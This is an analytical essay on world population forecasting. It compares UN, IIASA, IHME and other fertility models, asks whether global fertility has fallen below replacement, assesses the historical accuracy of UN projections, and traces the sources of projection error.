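The centre also combines statistical models with specialists' judgements about fertility, mortality, migration and education. In 2020 it assumed that rates in countries with low fertility would converge on 1.75 children per woman by 2200. Taiwan's fertility rate, which was 1.04 in 2017, would therefore rise throughout this century.

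The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways give climate researchers population projections based on the same assumptions about development as their figures for income and energy use, but the scenarios have no probabilities attached. In the central scenario, SSP2, population peaks around 2080 and is about 10 billion in 2100, close to the UN's 10.2 billion. The agreement may be partly a coincidence. IIASA projects a faster fertility decline in Africa than the UN, which lowers its population total, but its long-run fertility level of 1.75 is higher than the UN's average of 1.62 for countries that have finished their decline, which would offset some of that effect.

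A projection by education can still be wrong if birth rates change within each group. In the example, suppose schooling doesn't expand but the less educated women come to average four children instead of six. The overall average is then 3.5, slightly lower than after the large expansion of schooling.

### IHME's model of family size

IHME's 2020 forecast depends even more on education, and adds contraception. It models completed family size, which is much steadier than the yearly fertility rate. Across countries below replacement between 1965 and 2017, the yearly rate rose in 29 per cent of the annual observations and completed family size in only 14 per cent. For the women born in one country in one year, the model is

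completed family size = a + b × C + s(E) + η

C is the share of women needing contraception who use a modern method, and E is average years of schooling, both measured when these women are 25. Women need contraception if they could become pregnant and don't currently want a child. The function s is a flexible curve, and η is whatever schooling and contraception don't explain. IHME forecasts C and E by extending each country's past rates of change, giving recent years more weight.

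Under these assumptions, the world's total fertility rate falls below 2.1 in 2034 and reaches 1.66 in 2100. IHME projected that the population would peak at about 9.7 billion in 2064 and fall to 8.8 billion by 2100. Its 95 per cent interval for 2100 is 6.8 to 11.8 billion, which includes the UN's current figure.

IHME also projected the population if schooling and contraception spread faster or slower than in its main forecast. If they spread slowly, the population would reach 13.6 billion in 2100 and still be growing. If every country met the UN's development targets for both by 2030, the population would peak in 2046 and fall to 6.3 billion by 2100. Many countries are not on course to meet those targets.

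The 2024 update, *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, left the outlook for mid-century almost unchanged. According to BioEdge (2026), it forecasts that fertility will be below replacement level in 76 per cent of countries and territories by 2050 and 97 per cent by 2100. The corresponding shares in the 2020 forecast were 77 and 94 per cent.

### Objections to the IHME forecast

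The demographers Leontine Alkema, Stuart Gietel-Basten and Tomáš Sobotka were among those who criticised IHME's 2020 forecast. Alkema had helped develop the UN's fertility model. IHME, for its part, objected that the UN had estimated how fertility recovers from low levels using only countries where it had recovered, leaving out others such as Thailand, South Korea, Canada and Greece.

Several features of IHME's model look weak. Schooling and contraception together account for 80.5 per cent of the variation in completed family size, but most of that variation probably lies between countries with six or seven children per woman and countries with two. A model can fit those differences well and still be little help in predicting whether a rich country will settle at 1.3 or 1.8.

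The unexplained part, η, matters more in such countries. IHME treats it as a random walk, in which the best forecast of any future value is the current one. So if women have fewer children than their schooling and access to contraception would suggest, the forecast carries that shortfall forward instead of letting it shrink. The UN's model pulls fertility back towards a long-run level. The record of low fertility is too short to show which approach is right for 2100, though the lack of any lasting return to replacement favours IHME's so far.

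Some of the results for individual countries are also hard to believe. Latvia loses 78 per cent of its population by 2100 and neighbouring Estonia only 37 per cent, although their fertility rates that year are similar, at 1.37 and 1.48. Migration must explain most of the difference. In Samoa, women still have 4.5 children in 2100 and the population grows fivefold. These countries are too small to matter for the world total, but the results suggest that the method can produce projections a specialist would have questioned.

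IHME's main evidence for its model was that it had smaller errors than the UN's method when tested on years left out of the fitting. This deserves some weight, but the data cover only 48 years, so no such test could check a forecast that runs for more than 80.

### Is the world already below replacement?

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's disagreement with the UN begins with its estimates of current births. He collects Latin American birth figures from official statistics for a course he teaches, and first noticed in 2019 that the UN's numbers were too high, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by the University of Pennsylvania. *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think* (Pielke, 2025) reports Fernández-Villaverde's figures for several countries, including 1.06 children per woman in Colombia, 1.44 in Iran and 1.48 in Turkey.

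He also points out that 2.1 is too low a threshold for the world. The Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level* puts it at 2.21, mainly because only 94 per cent of girls worldwide survive to childbearing age. Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick use about 2.20.

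The UN estimates that world fertility in 2024 was 2.25 births per woman, only 2 per cent above replacement level. A shortfall of about 3 million from the 132 million annual births would put the world below replacement. Aris reports that 37 countries, which account for only about 13 per cent of the world's births, recently recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a difference of 9.3 per cent. That is already more than half of the 3 million.

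Much less is known about the other 87 per cent. If births there matched the UN's projections, world fertility would be about 2.22, just above replacement. If the 9.3 per cent shortfall applied everywhere, the rate would be about 2.04. But extending the shortfall to all countries would be a mistake, because those that publish birth statistics promptly are unlikely to be typical of those that don't, which include much of Africa.

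Other organisations' estimates also don't settle whether world fertility has fallen below replacement. The Population Reference Bureau put it at 2.2 in 2025, and the US Census Bureau put it at 2.29. Fernández-Villaverde himself estimated in Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024) that fertility had fallen to between 2.1 and 2.2 in 2023 and was already below replacement, whereas the 2026 paper says this is likely "as of 2026". It seems about as likely as not that world fertility has fallen below replacement.

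The exact date when world fertility falls below replacement level matters less than it sounds. The UN's central projection puts it about two decades away, but only because fertility falls so slowly in that projection. When the decline is that slow, a difference of a few hundredths of a child per woman can move the date by ten years.

### A peak of 9 billion in 2056

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, fitted a single-factor model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950. In general, such a model splits each country's history into a part that all countries share and a part of its own:

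f(i, t) = λ(i) × F(t) + c(i, t)

F(t) is the common component in year t, λ(i) is how strongly country i responds to it, and c(i, t) contains the country's own trend and fluctuations.

The common component peaked in 1978, and the paper concludes that the countries' own trends drive fertility down today. Of these trends, 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. This counts somewhat against explanations that rely on one recent worldwide shock, such as smartphones. But 219 downward trends also look a lot like the result of a common cause, which is difficult to separate from country-specific causes once each country has its own trend.

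Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, summarises their explanation as modernity itself, which makes it easy to remain childless and hard to have a third child. They offer this as a conjecture, having concluded that none of the usual explanations fits a fertility decline concentrated in poorer countries and among less educated women.

Because women have whole numbers of children, the average can fall a long way when fewer women have more than two and more have none. Imagine 100 women, of whom 15 have no children, 20 have one, 40 have two, 20 have three and 5 have four. They average 1.8. If nobody has more than two, the average falls to 1.5. If ten of the women with two children then have none instead, it falls to 1.3. The paper says it takes "very little" to get from 1.8 to 1.3, which seems too strong, since 35 of the 100 women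 in this example had to have fewer children.

In the paper's conclusion, which Sawyer (2026) reproduces in *New Paper*, the economists guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia and settle around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps near 1.5 in northern Europe. They think only very religious societies are likely to sustain 1.8. They allow for a small rebound as women stop postponing births. They base these levels on their judgement of gender roles, schooling and economic prospects, much as the Wittgenstein Centre bases its assumptions on the judgement of its experts.

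The claim that world population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056 is much stronger than the claim that world fertility is already below replacement. The UN projects about 9.9 billion people for that year. If death rates are the same in both projections, the lower figure requires roughly 0.9 billion fewer births over thirty years, out of about 4 billion. World fertility would have to average about 1.7 births per woman over the period, compared with nearly 2.2 in the UN's projection.

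Fertility could do that by falling steadily from 2.2 to about 1.2 children per woman over thirty years, almost exactly the pace since 1990, when the rate was 3.31. Or it could fall to 1.6 within a decade, at about twice that pace, and stay there. The UN instead projects that fertility will fall from 2.25 in 2024 to 1.84 in 2100, about one-sixth of the pace since 1990.

Fertility decline will probably slow at some point, since much of the past fall came from countries that went from five or six children per woman to two. There is little sign of a slowdown yet. Kishenin, Zinina and Maksimova (2024), in *The intensity of fertility decline is increasing worldwide*, find that yearly fertility rates have been falling faster everywhere since the early 2010s. This is partly because women in more developed countries are having children later, but women are also having fewer children.

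Africa is the biggest obstacle to such an early peak. IHME estimates that fertility in sub-Saharan Africa was 4.6 in 2017, and the region will have a growing share of the world's young women. For world fertility to fall to 1.2 by 2056, most of Africa would have to be well below replacement within thirty years. A peak below the UN's 10.3 billion seems likely on present evidence, but a peak as low as 9 billion would require nearly every trend to favor a smaller population.

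### How much each assumption contributes

IHME compared its 2020 forecast with the UN's 2019 revision, which projected 10.9 billion people in 2100. The table shows how much lower IHME's figures were.

| Region | Fewer people in 2100 | Fewer births, 2017–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 702 million | 891 million |
| South Asia | 584 million | 630 million |
| Southeast Asia, East Asia and Oceania | 447 million | 402 million |
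| Rest of the world | about 360 million | about 250 million |
| World | about 2.1 billion | about 2.2 billion |

Total deaths differed by only 82 million, so nearly the whole gap came from births. IHME attributed a third of it to a faster decline in African fertility and two-thirds to lower fertility in countries already below replacement, especially China and India.

The UN has since lowered its projection for 2100 to 10.2 billion, closing about a third of the gap with IHME's. Kishenin and colleagues find that IIASA, IHME and the UN all now allow for fertility staying very low, whereas projections made before about 2020 usually had it slowly returning to replacement level.

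IHME's forecast was low when it was published six years ago, but for some countries it now looks high. It forecast a fertility rate of 1.47 for China in 2100, but the rate was already about 0.96 in 2025. For Colombia it forecast 1.45, well above the 1.06 that Fernández-Villaverde reports. These are yearly rates, which may recover a little when women stop postponing births, whereas IHME first forecast how many children women would have over their lifetimes. Still, both countries' rates would have to rise substantially to reach IHME's figures.

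Most of the 0.9 billion gap between the UN's projection and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's comes from how far fertility falls after 2026. Their different estimates of current fertility explain little of it. If the true rate is 2.20 instead of 2.25, and the difference persists, there would be about 90 million fewer births by 2056, a tenth of the gap. Even a true rate of 2.1 would account for less than a third.

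The pace of fertility decline in Africa matters so much because its effect compounds over generations. Nigeria had 206 million people in 2017 by IHME's estimate. Suppose 120 million of them are in the generation that will have children next. In the central column of the table, women in three successive generations have 4.0, 2.6 and 1.8 children who survive to adulthood. The other columns change each number by 0.3. Suppose also that three-quarters of the first generation of children, and all of the later ones, are still alive in 2100.

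| Nigerians alive in 2100, millions | 0.3 fewer children | Central | 0.3 more children |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation of children | 167 | 180 | 193 |
| Second | 255 | 312 | 374 |
| Third | 191 | 281 | 393 |
| Total | 613 | 773 | 960 |

A difference of 0.3 children per woman hardly changes the size of the first generation, but it changes the third by about 100 million people. The highest and lowest totals differ by almost 350 million people.

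The central total is close to IHME's own forecast for Nigeria, 791 million. In IHME's scenario where countries meet the development targets, Nigeria has only 409 million people in 2100, even though its fertility rate that year is 1.57, close to the 1.69 in the main forecast. Two projections can have nearly the same fertility rate at the end of the century and still differ by hundreds of millions of people, because fertility falls faster in one than in the other.

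For countries already below replacement, the level at which fertility eventually settles matters more than the path it takes to get there. According to the press release *World population likely to shrink after mid-century* (2020), a rise of 0.1 births per woman would add about 500 million people in 2100. Small disagreements about where fertility will settle in China and India can therefore separate the central projections by a billion people or more.

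### Whether causes improve a forecast

Suppose fertility depends on a cause such as schooling, with strength b. Then

error in fertility = b × (error in schooling) + error in everything else

Including schooling helps only if schooling is easier to predict than fertility and b stays the same. Both assumptions seem reasonable for much of Africa over the next twenty years. The future mothers are already in school or have just left it, and fertility is still high enough for education to make a large difference.

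To project fertility in the 2080s, IHME must also forecast how much schooling mothers will have by then. Such forecasts matter a great deal, since IHME's slow scenario has 7.3 billion more people than the one that meets the development targets. Education and contraception are somewhat easier to forecast far ahead because they have ceilings, as no more than 100 per cent of women can have access to contraception. But once a country is near the ceiling, they can no longer explain changes in its fertility. Sweden's rate rose to almost 2.0 and fell back to about 1.4 without any comparable change in either. The two causes are therefore most useful for projecting fertility in Africa and least useful in the low-fertility countries, which accounted for two-thirds of IHME's difference from the UN, with Africa accounting for the rest.

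The value of b may also change. If fertility is now falling fastest among less educated women, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick report, extra schooling will lower fertility by less than it used to. A model fitted to older data would then project fertility that is too high in countries where schooling spreads slowly, and might overstate the effect of expanding schooling faster.

Earth4All, an international group of scientists and economists, went furthest in modelling the causes of population change. In 2023 it published results from a system-dynamics model, in which population, income, inequality and the environment affect one another. If recent trends continued, the population would peak at 8.6 billion around 2050 and fall to about 7 billion by 2100. With very large investments in education, health and reducing poverty, it would peak at 8.5 billion around 2040 and fall to about 6 billion.

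The early part of this projection already looks wrong. The world had 8.3 billion people in mid-2026 and was adding about 69 million a year, so it should pass 8.6 billion in about 2031. Growth would then have to stop almost immediately for the projected peak to be right.

A model that includes the causes of fertility change can be used to estimate how much smaller Nigeria's population would be if more girls finished school, which the UN's model cannot. That makes it valuable for policy even if its central forecast is no better. The case for using schooling in the central forecast is good up to about mid-century and weak after that. The UN's method and the country trends of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick don't require a schooling forecast, but each requires a judgement about where falling fertility will stop.

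## How past projections of the world total turned out

In 1945 Frank Notestein, a Princeton demographer who later became the first director of the UN Population Division, projected that the world's population would grow from about 2.2 billion to 3.3 billion by 2000. It passed 6 billion before then, so it grew about three and a half times as much as he expected, as Wyman points out in *The Projection Problem* (2003). Thomas Buettner, a former assistant director of the Division, says in a 2020 history of the UN's projections that the estimate "failed spectacularly". But Notestein's 1945 paper also correctly described the demographic transition, which is still the basis of the UN's projections.

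The UN's first projection, made in 1951, was also far too low. It projected a population of 3.28 billion for 1980, but the actual figure was 4.45 billion. Its starting figure for 1950, 2.41 billion, was about 5 per cent below the 2019 revision's estimate, but most of the shortfall came from underestimating growth. The same percentage growth from a correct starting figure would have given about 3.5 billion, still roughly a billion too few. According to Keilman's *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (1998), the 1951 projection assumed that birth and death rates would stay at their 1946–48 levels, just as death rates were starting to fall quickly.

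By 1957 the UN had raised its projection of the world's 1980 population to 4.22 billion, almost a billion more than it had projected in 1951. Its projections since then have been much closer to the actual totals.

### The UN's record since 1951

The projected totals in this table come from the United Nations' *World Population Totals for 1980*, which lists what each revision up to 2002 projected. The later estimates come from the 2024 revision.

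| Revision | Target year | Years ahead | Projected, billions | Later estimate, billions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 1980 | 29 | 3.28 | 4.45 | −26.3% |
| 1954 | 1980 | 26 | 3.63 | 4.45 | −18.4% |
| 1957 | 1980 | 23 | 4.22 | 4.45 | −5.2% |
| 1957 | 2000 | 43 | 6.28 | 6.17 | +1.8% |
| 1963 | 2000 | 37 | 6.13 | 6.17 | −0.6% |
| 1968 | 1980 | 12 | 4.46 | 4.45 | +0.2% |
| 1968 | 2000 | 32 | 6.49 | 6.17 | +5.2% |
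| 1973 | 2000 | 27 | 6.25 | 6.17 | +1.3% |
| 1980 | 2000 | 20 | 6.12 | 6.17 | −0.8% |
| 1980 | 2025 | 45 | 8.19 | 8.23 | −0.5% |
| 1990 | 2000 | 10 | 6.26 | 6.17 | +1.5% |
| 1990 | 2025 | 35 | 8.50 | 8.23 | +3.3% |
| 1994 | 2025 | 31 | 8.29 | 8.23 | +0.7% |
| 1998 | 2025 | 27 | 7.82 | 8.23 | −5.0% |
| 2002 | 2025 | 23 | 7.85 | 8.23 | −4.6% |

Errors below 1 per cent mean little, because the UN and US Census Bureau estimates of the present population differ by nearly that much. The 2025 figure is also provisional, because it is a projection from the 2024 revision.

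Even so, this is a good record for projections made 20 to 45 years ahead. The best result is probably the 1980 revision's figure for 2025, which was within 1 per cent after 45 years. The 1982 and 1984 revisions were equally accurate.

Some of this accuracy was luck. The 1998 and 2002 revisions had about twenty more years of data than the 1980 revision and a much shorter period to project, yet their errors for 2025 were around ten times as large. The 1968 revision's near-perfect figure for 1980 was also partly luck. Keilman found that its growth rate was too low until 1975 and too high afterwards, so the projected total happened to match the true one in 1980. By 2000 the projected total was 5 per cent too high.

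### Why published error rates differ

The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by an American expert panel, reports larger errors for some of the same projections. It gives an error of 3.6 per cent for the UN's 6.28 billion figure, published in 1958, and 7 per cent for the 1968 projection. The panel compared both with 6.06 billion, the UN's 1998 estimate of the 2000 population. The UN has since raised that estimate to 6.17 billion, which halves the first error and reduces the second to about 5 per cent.

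The new estimate also changes the direction of some errors. The panel found it "somewhat surprising" that every past projection for 2000 had been too high, but six of the 13 revisions from 1957 to 1996 now look too low. Estimates of past population often change. The UN's yearbooks changed their 1950 estimate 17 times between 1951 and 1996, usually upwards.

Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) is more favourable, reporting that most projections were within 1 or 2 per cent and none was out by more than 5 per cent. It leaves out the worst projections because it starts with the 1968 revision, although a footnote says that those from the 1950s were often more than 10 per cent out. The 1968 projection for 2000 was out by 5 per cent or slightly more.

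Wyman drew the opposite conclusion from the history of projections, expressing "little faith" in those over 25 years and none in those over 50. This judgement relies heavily on Notestein's 1945 estimate and on national forecasts for the United States. It is too harsh on the UN's world totals after 1957, but it is a fair warning that projections can fail when death or birth rates change in ways nobody has seen before.

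### How errors grow with the length of the forecast

Projections are normally less accurate further into the future, but this pattern is weak for the world total. Across all UN projections for 1980, 2000 and 2025 from the 1957 revision onwards, the average error, ignoring direction, is 1.1 per cent up to 12 years ahead, 2.5 per cent from 16 to 27 years and 1.9 per cent from 29 to 45 years. The average is slightly lower for the longest projections than for the middle group mainly because the middle group includes the low projections made from 1998 to 2002. With only three target years, these averages are a weak guide to how accurate the next 40-year projection will be.

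Keilman measured errors in the growth rate instead of the total, which gives a clearer pattern:

| Years ahead | Average error in yearly growth rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.13 |
| 5–10 | 0.20 |
| 10–15 | 0.24 |
| 15–20 | 0.31 |
| 20–25 | 0.24 |

If these errors all went in the same direction, they would add up to about 1.7 per cent of the total after ten years and 5.6 per cent after 25. Usually they partly cancel, as they did in the 1968 revision. Keilman's figures are therefore consistent with the smaller errors in the world total, even though an error of 0.24 points is more than a tenth of a 1.8 per cent growth rate.

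The National Research Council reports much larger errors of 4.8 per cent after five years, 12.2 per cent after 20 and 17.2 per cent after 30. These are averages for individual countries, with tiny countries counting as much as China. Errors for the world are smaller because countries that grow faster than projected offset those that grow more slowly than projected.

It is less clear whether the UN has become better at projecting. Keilman found a clear improvement between the 1950s and the late 1980s. The National Research Council, which examined projections from the 1970s onward, found little improvement when it compared forecasts of equal length. Both findings could be right if most of the progress came early, when the UN first obtained usable data for much of the world. The errors for 2025 don't suggest much improvement since then.

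### Did the UN do better than a simple rule?

A close projection does not necessarily show skill, since most people alive at the start of a 20-year projection are still alive at the end. One test of skill is to compare the UN's projections with a rule that requires no knowledge of births or deaths, and the obvious rule is constant growth. According to an IIASA study, *Scenarios for the World Population in the Next Century*, few demographers would dare to project constant growth, but many other people see it as the most natural point of reference.

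The rule takes the percentage growth of the five years before the start and repeats it. For example, there were 3.69 billion people in 1970, 10.8 per cent more than in 1965. Six more steps at that pace give

3.69 × 1.108^6 = 6.8 billion

for 2000, which is about 11 per cent too high. The UN's 1973 revision, which also started from 1970, was 1.3 per cent too high.

The next table repeats the calculation for six start years, using the 2024 revision's population estimates. It also includes a second rule, under which the world keeps adding the same number of people each year.

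| Start | Target | UN error | Constant growth rate | Constant yearly increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2000 | −0.6% | +5.1% | −15.4% |
| 1965 | 2000 | +5.2% | +9.3% | −9.8% |
| 1970 | 2000 | +1.3% | +10.8% | −5.1% |
| 1980 | 2000 | −0.6% | +2.7% | −3.5% |
| 1980 | 2025 | −0.6% | +19.9% | −4.7% |
| 1990 | 2025 | +2.9% | +21.6% | +3.8% |
| 2000 | 2025 | −4.6% | +6.0% | +0.1% |

The UN's projections were more accurate than assuming constant growth in every row, with an average error of 2.3 per cent against 10.8 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the simple rules, because they start from population estimates that the UN didn't have at the time. The UN's advantage is largest for the projections made in 1982 and 1992, when it correctly expected the growth rate to fall a long way by 2025.

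A more demanding test is to compare the UN's projections with a forecast that assumes the world adds the same number of people every year. Forecasts made this way did badly if they started in the 1960s, when the yearly increase was still rising. Starting in 1990, they were almost as accurate as the UN's, and starting in 2000, they were much more accurate. The world added about 83 million people a year in the late 1990s and averaged about 82 million a year over the next 25 years, while the UN's 2002 revision had projected an average of about 71 million.

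The rule of a constant yearly increase worked partly by luck, since nothing in demography keeps that increase constant. Nobody in 1960 could have known that one simple rule would work for a while and then the other. The UN's method came close in both periods because it accounted for the number of women of childbearing age as well as the fall in their fertility. But its projections from around 2000 show less skill than their 5 per cent errors suggest.

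The National Research Council made a similar comparison for individual countries. The table gives average errors after correcting the projections for mistakes in the starting population.

| Years ahead | Actual projections | Constant growth rate | No growth at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.7% | 17.4% |
| 20 | 10.4% | 14.5% | 30.6% |
| 30 | 15.6% | 22.6% | 41.0% |

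Demographers' projections were hardly more accurate than assuming a constant growth rate over five years, but their error was nearly a third smaller over 30 years. Growth rates change little in a few years, so accounting for why they change improves accuracy mainly over longer periods.

It may take decades to see which projection method is most accurate, because all three give similar totals for 2050. If world population kept growing by 0.83 per cent a year, it would reach about 10.1 billion in 2050. If it kept growing by 69 million a year, it would reach about 10.0 billion, and the UN projects 9.7 billion. For 2100, the totals are more than 15 billion, about 13.4 billion and 10.2 billion respectively.

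### Errors in growth

The error in projected growth is usually much larger than the error in the total, because the people already alive at the start make the total look accurate. If the starting population is right, then

error in growth = error in total × (final population ÷ growth)

with both errors in per cent. From 1965 to 2000, the population grew by 2.84 billion to 6.17 billion. The 5.2 per cent error in the 1968 revision's total was thus an error of about 11 per cent in growth.

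The percentage error in growth exceeds the error in the total by a larger factor when growth is small compared with the population. The 2002 revision projected an increase of 1.78 billion people between 2000 and 2025, and the actual increase was 2.06 billion. Its growth was therefore 14 per cent too low, while its total for 2025 was 4.6 per cent too low. A quarter of the error in the total came from the starting population, which was about 100 million too low. Notestein's estimate had an error of 47 per cent in the total and 72 per cent in growth.

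The error in the total is mostly sufficient for questions about overall size, such as how much food the world will need in 2050, but questions about change, such as how much more food it will need than today, call for the error in growth. The UN expects about 2 billion more people between now and the peak, so an error of only 5 per cent in the peak population would be an error of about 25 per cent in that growth.

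### The eventual plateau and the figures for 2100

Until 2010, the UN's regular revisions projected population no further than 2050. The UN covered later dates in separate long-range reports, the seventh of which was *World Population to 2300* (2004). The table shows the level at which each medium projection eventually settled.

| Report | Based on the revision of | Eventual population, billions |
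|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1968 | about 12 |
| 1981 | 1978 | 10.5 |
| 1982 | 1980 | 10.2 |
| 1992 | 1990 | 11.6 |
| 1998 | 1996 | just under 11 |
| 2000 | 1998 | about 10 |
| 2004 | 2002 | 9 |

Projections had been higher still in the 1960s. According to an essay from IPPNW (2023), an international physicians' group, standard projections then had the 1963 population of 3.2 billion doubling before 2000 and again early in the twenty-first century, which would be nearly 13 billion. But some projections were low. In 1973, Scientific American's *The Prospects for a Stationary World Population* projected that the population would level off at about 8.4 billion by 2100.

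These projections plateau because demographers assumed replacement fertility. According to N-IUSSP, a demography magazine, long-term projections usually hold fertility and mortality at levels that keep growth near zero, and so lose much of their interest. The reports differed in how many people they projected there would be by the time fertility reached replacement.

Since 2010 every revision has run to 2100:

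| Revision | Projected for 2050, billions | Projected for 2100, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| 2012 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| 2015 | 9.7 | 11.2 |
| 2017 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| 2019 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| 2022 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 2024 | 9.7 | 10.2 |

The projected world population for 2100 rose by 1.1 billion in five years and then fell by almost as much, while the projection for 2050 has hardly changed since 2012. The rise came mostly from slow fertility declines in Africa, and the later fall from lower fertility in China and elsewhere. The current projection for 2100 is still within the 95 per cent range of 9.5 to 13.2 billion that Liu and Raftery's 2018 paper gives for the earlier projection of 11.2 billion.

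### What the changes say about reliability

When two projections of the same figure differ, at least one must be wrong by half the difference or more. The 2015 and 2024 revisions differ by a billion people for 2100, so one or both must be wrong by at least half a billion. One or both of the long-range reports of 1974 and 2004 must be wrong by at least 1.5 billion about where the population would settle. The errors could be far larger, because the actual population may fall outside the range of all the projections.

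For the same reason, a projection that stops changing is not necessarily right. In 2000 the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, described "excellent agreement" among the main demographic organisations' central projections for the next hundred years, except possibly IIASA's. By 2001, according to the Population Reference Bureau, their central figures for 2100 differed by a billion or more. Forecasters who share data and assumptions can agree closely and then all have to revise their projections.

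Some critics expect the UN to keep lowering its projections, as it has recently. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) argues that the UN has "consistently underestimated population decline" and that its next forecast will probably put the peak much earlier. The first claim doesn't fit the longer record. The UN's 2010 projection for 2100 was slightly lower than its current one, and its projections for 2025 made between 1996 and 2002 were all too low.

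A revision can also make a projection less accurate. The UN's 1990 projection for 2025 was 3.3 per cent too high. By 1998 the UN had cut it by 680 million, which left it 5.0 per cent too low. Anyone who then expected the cuts to continue would have been even further out. Revisions could also cut the projection for 2100 too far, although recent birth figures in many countries are a better reason to expect another cut than the previous cuts are.

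If the UN took full account of the latest evidence in each revision, the next revision would be about as likely to raise the projection as to lower it. Instead, the figure for 2100 rose twice, stayed level once and then fell three times in a row. This could mean that the UN reacts slowly to new evidence, in which case 10.2 billion is probably still too high. But with only six changes, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

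The good record since 1957 gives only limited support to any figure for 2100. The UN's regular revisions have so far been checked over at most 45 years, but the 2024 revision looks 76 years ahead. When the UN made its projections for 2000 and 2025, most of the people included in them had already been born or had mothers who had been. The 1994 revision, which projected 9.83 billion people for 2050, will be the first regular revision that we can check over more than fifty years.

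## Where the errors came from

The UN's projections for individual countries have been much less accurate than its world totals, because a projection that is too high for one country can offset one that is too low for another. The UN's 1984 projections for 1995, for example, were about 36 million too low for India and about 35 million too high for Nigeria.

### Errors that cancel

In *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, Bulatao calculated how much each country's error changed the projected world total. The table gives the results for three countries in the UN's 1984 projections for 1995, in people per 1,000 of the world's population. A minus sign means the error made the projected population too small.

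| Country | Starting population | Births | Deaths | Migration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.6 | −5.3 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −5.3 |
| India | 0.0 | −6.4 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −6.3 |
| Nigeria | +4.1 | +1.8 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +6.2 |

The errors for China, India and Nigeria add up to about 100 million people if their direction is ignored, but by luck they partly cancelled, and together they made the world total only about 30 million too low. The UN had projected too few births in China and India, while its projection for Nigeria was too high, mostly because it started from an inflated population. Correcting only Nigeria's starting population would have increased the combined error to about 54 million. For this reason, Bulatao warns that better data for some countries could have unexpected effects on the world total.

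Unlike other errors, migration errors have to cancel in the world total. For example, forecasters repeatedly projected too little migration into the United States and too little out of Mexico.

Bulatao examined seven UN and World Bank forecasts made between 1973 and 1994. When country errors are added up regardless of direction, the three countries with the largest overestimates and the three with the largest underestimates typically account for about half of the world total. China, India, Nigeria and the United States accounted for almost 40 per cent on average. China accounted for more than half of the total error in the 1973 forecast for five years ahead.

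These countries matter because they are large, though demographers project the populations of large countries more accurately than those of small ones. The National Research Council found that 20-year projections had an average error of 4 per cent for countries with at least 100 million people and 19 per cent for countries with fewer than a million.

The average error in country projections rose from 4.8 per cent after five years to about 17 per cent after 30. A few very bad projections pulled up the average, so it overstates the typical error. The median was about 2 per cent after five years, 8 per cent after 20 and 12 per cent after 30. In the Middle East and North Africa, the average error was almost 25 per cent after 25 years, partly because forecasters did not foresee how many workers would move to the oil states.

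### Which part of the projection was wrong

Bulatao splits the error in a country's projected population like this:

ln(P\*/P) = ln(P₀\*/P₀) + (b\* − b)t − (d\* − d)t + (m\* − m)t

P₀ is the starting population and P is the population t years later. b, d and m are the yearly rates of births, deaths and net migration per person. An asterisk marks a projected or assumed value.

If the starting population is 3 per cent too high (about the average error across countries) and the projected birth rate is too high by 2 per 1,000, the total error is roughly 4 per cent after five years, 7 per cent after 20 and 13 per cent after 50. The starting population accounts for three-quarters of the error after five years but less than a quarter after 50.

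Past errors follow the same pattern. According to the National Research Council, errors in the starting population explain at least 60 per cent of the variation in errors between countries after five years, about 20 per cent after 20 years and 10 per cent after 30. Fertility explains three to four times as much as mortality. Migration explains at least as much as fertility, but fertility's effect grows as forecasts get longer, while migration's stays about the same. Bulatao's method gives the starting population a smaller role in short forecasts but otherwise leads to similar conclusions.

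| Length of forecast | Main source of error for a country | Main source for the world |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Starting population | Starting population |
| 20 years | Fertility and migration | Usually fertility |
| 50 years | Probably fertility | Almost certainly fertility |

The last row is an inference, because neither study goes beyond 30 years. The inference seems safe, since a projection with too many births will eventually have too many mothers as well.

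Keilman found that errors in world birth and death rates were almost equal between 1950 and 1990, at 2.3 and 2.2 per 1,000. But the 1957 revision distorts this comparison. It put the birth rate 5.5 per 1,000 too high on average and the death rate 7.0 too high, so much of the error cancelled and its population totals were fairly accurate. In the 1968 revision, the average errors were 2.3 for births and only 0.6 for deaths.

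Birth and death errors often offset each other. In 41 per cent of the country projections Bulatao studied, forecasters expected both too many births and too many deaths, probably because countries developed faster than expected, which lowered both. In another 20 per cent, they expected too few of both. Offsets between components hide about 40 per cent of the error in a typical country projection.

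### Poor starting data

A projection can start from inaccurate estimates of current birth, death or migration rates, as well as of the current population. Bulatao finds that these starting errors together make up more than half of the total error in forecasts of up to 25 years.

Nigeria is the clearest example of a forecast starting from an inflated population. According to Keilman, demographers expected its 1991 census to count 123 million people, but it counted 88 million. This error made Nigeria the largest overestimate in most of the forecasts Bulatao examined. But Nigerians have disputed their censuses for decades, according to Data for India's *Population projections and their track record*. If the 1991 census missed many people, the earlier projections were less wrong than they now appear.

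India's censuses are more reliable. A follow-up survey found that the 2011 count had missed 2.3 per cent of the population, compared with 4.0 per cent in Bangladesh that year. UN projections made five or six years before each of India's last three censuses came within about 1 percentage point of the result. But by November 2024 India still hadn't begun the census due in 2021, so the UN's 2024 revision relied on a count from 2011. A 1 per cent error in India's population would be nearly 15 million people. India's regular surveys of births and child deaths reduce the risk of a much larger error, though they can't replace a full count.

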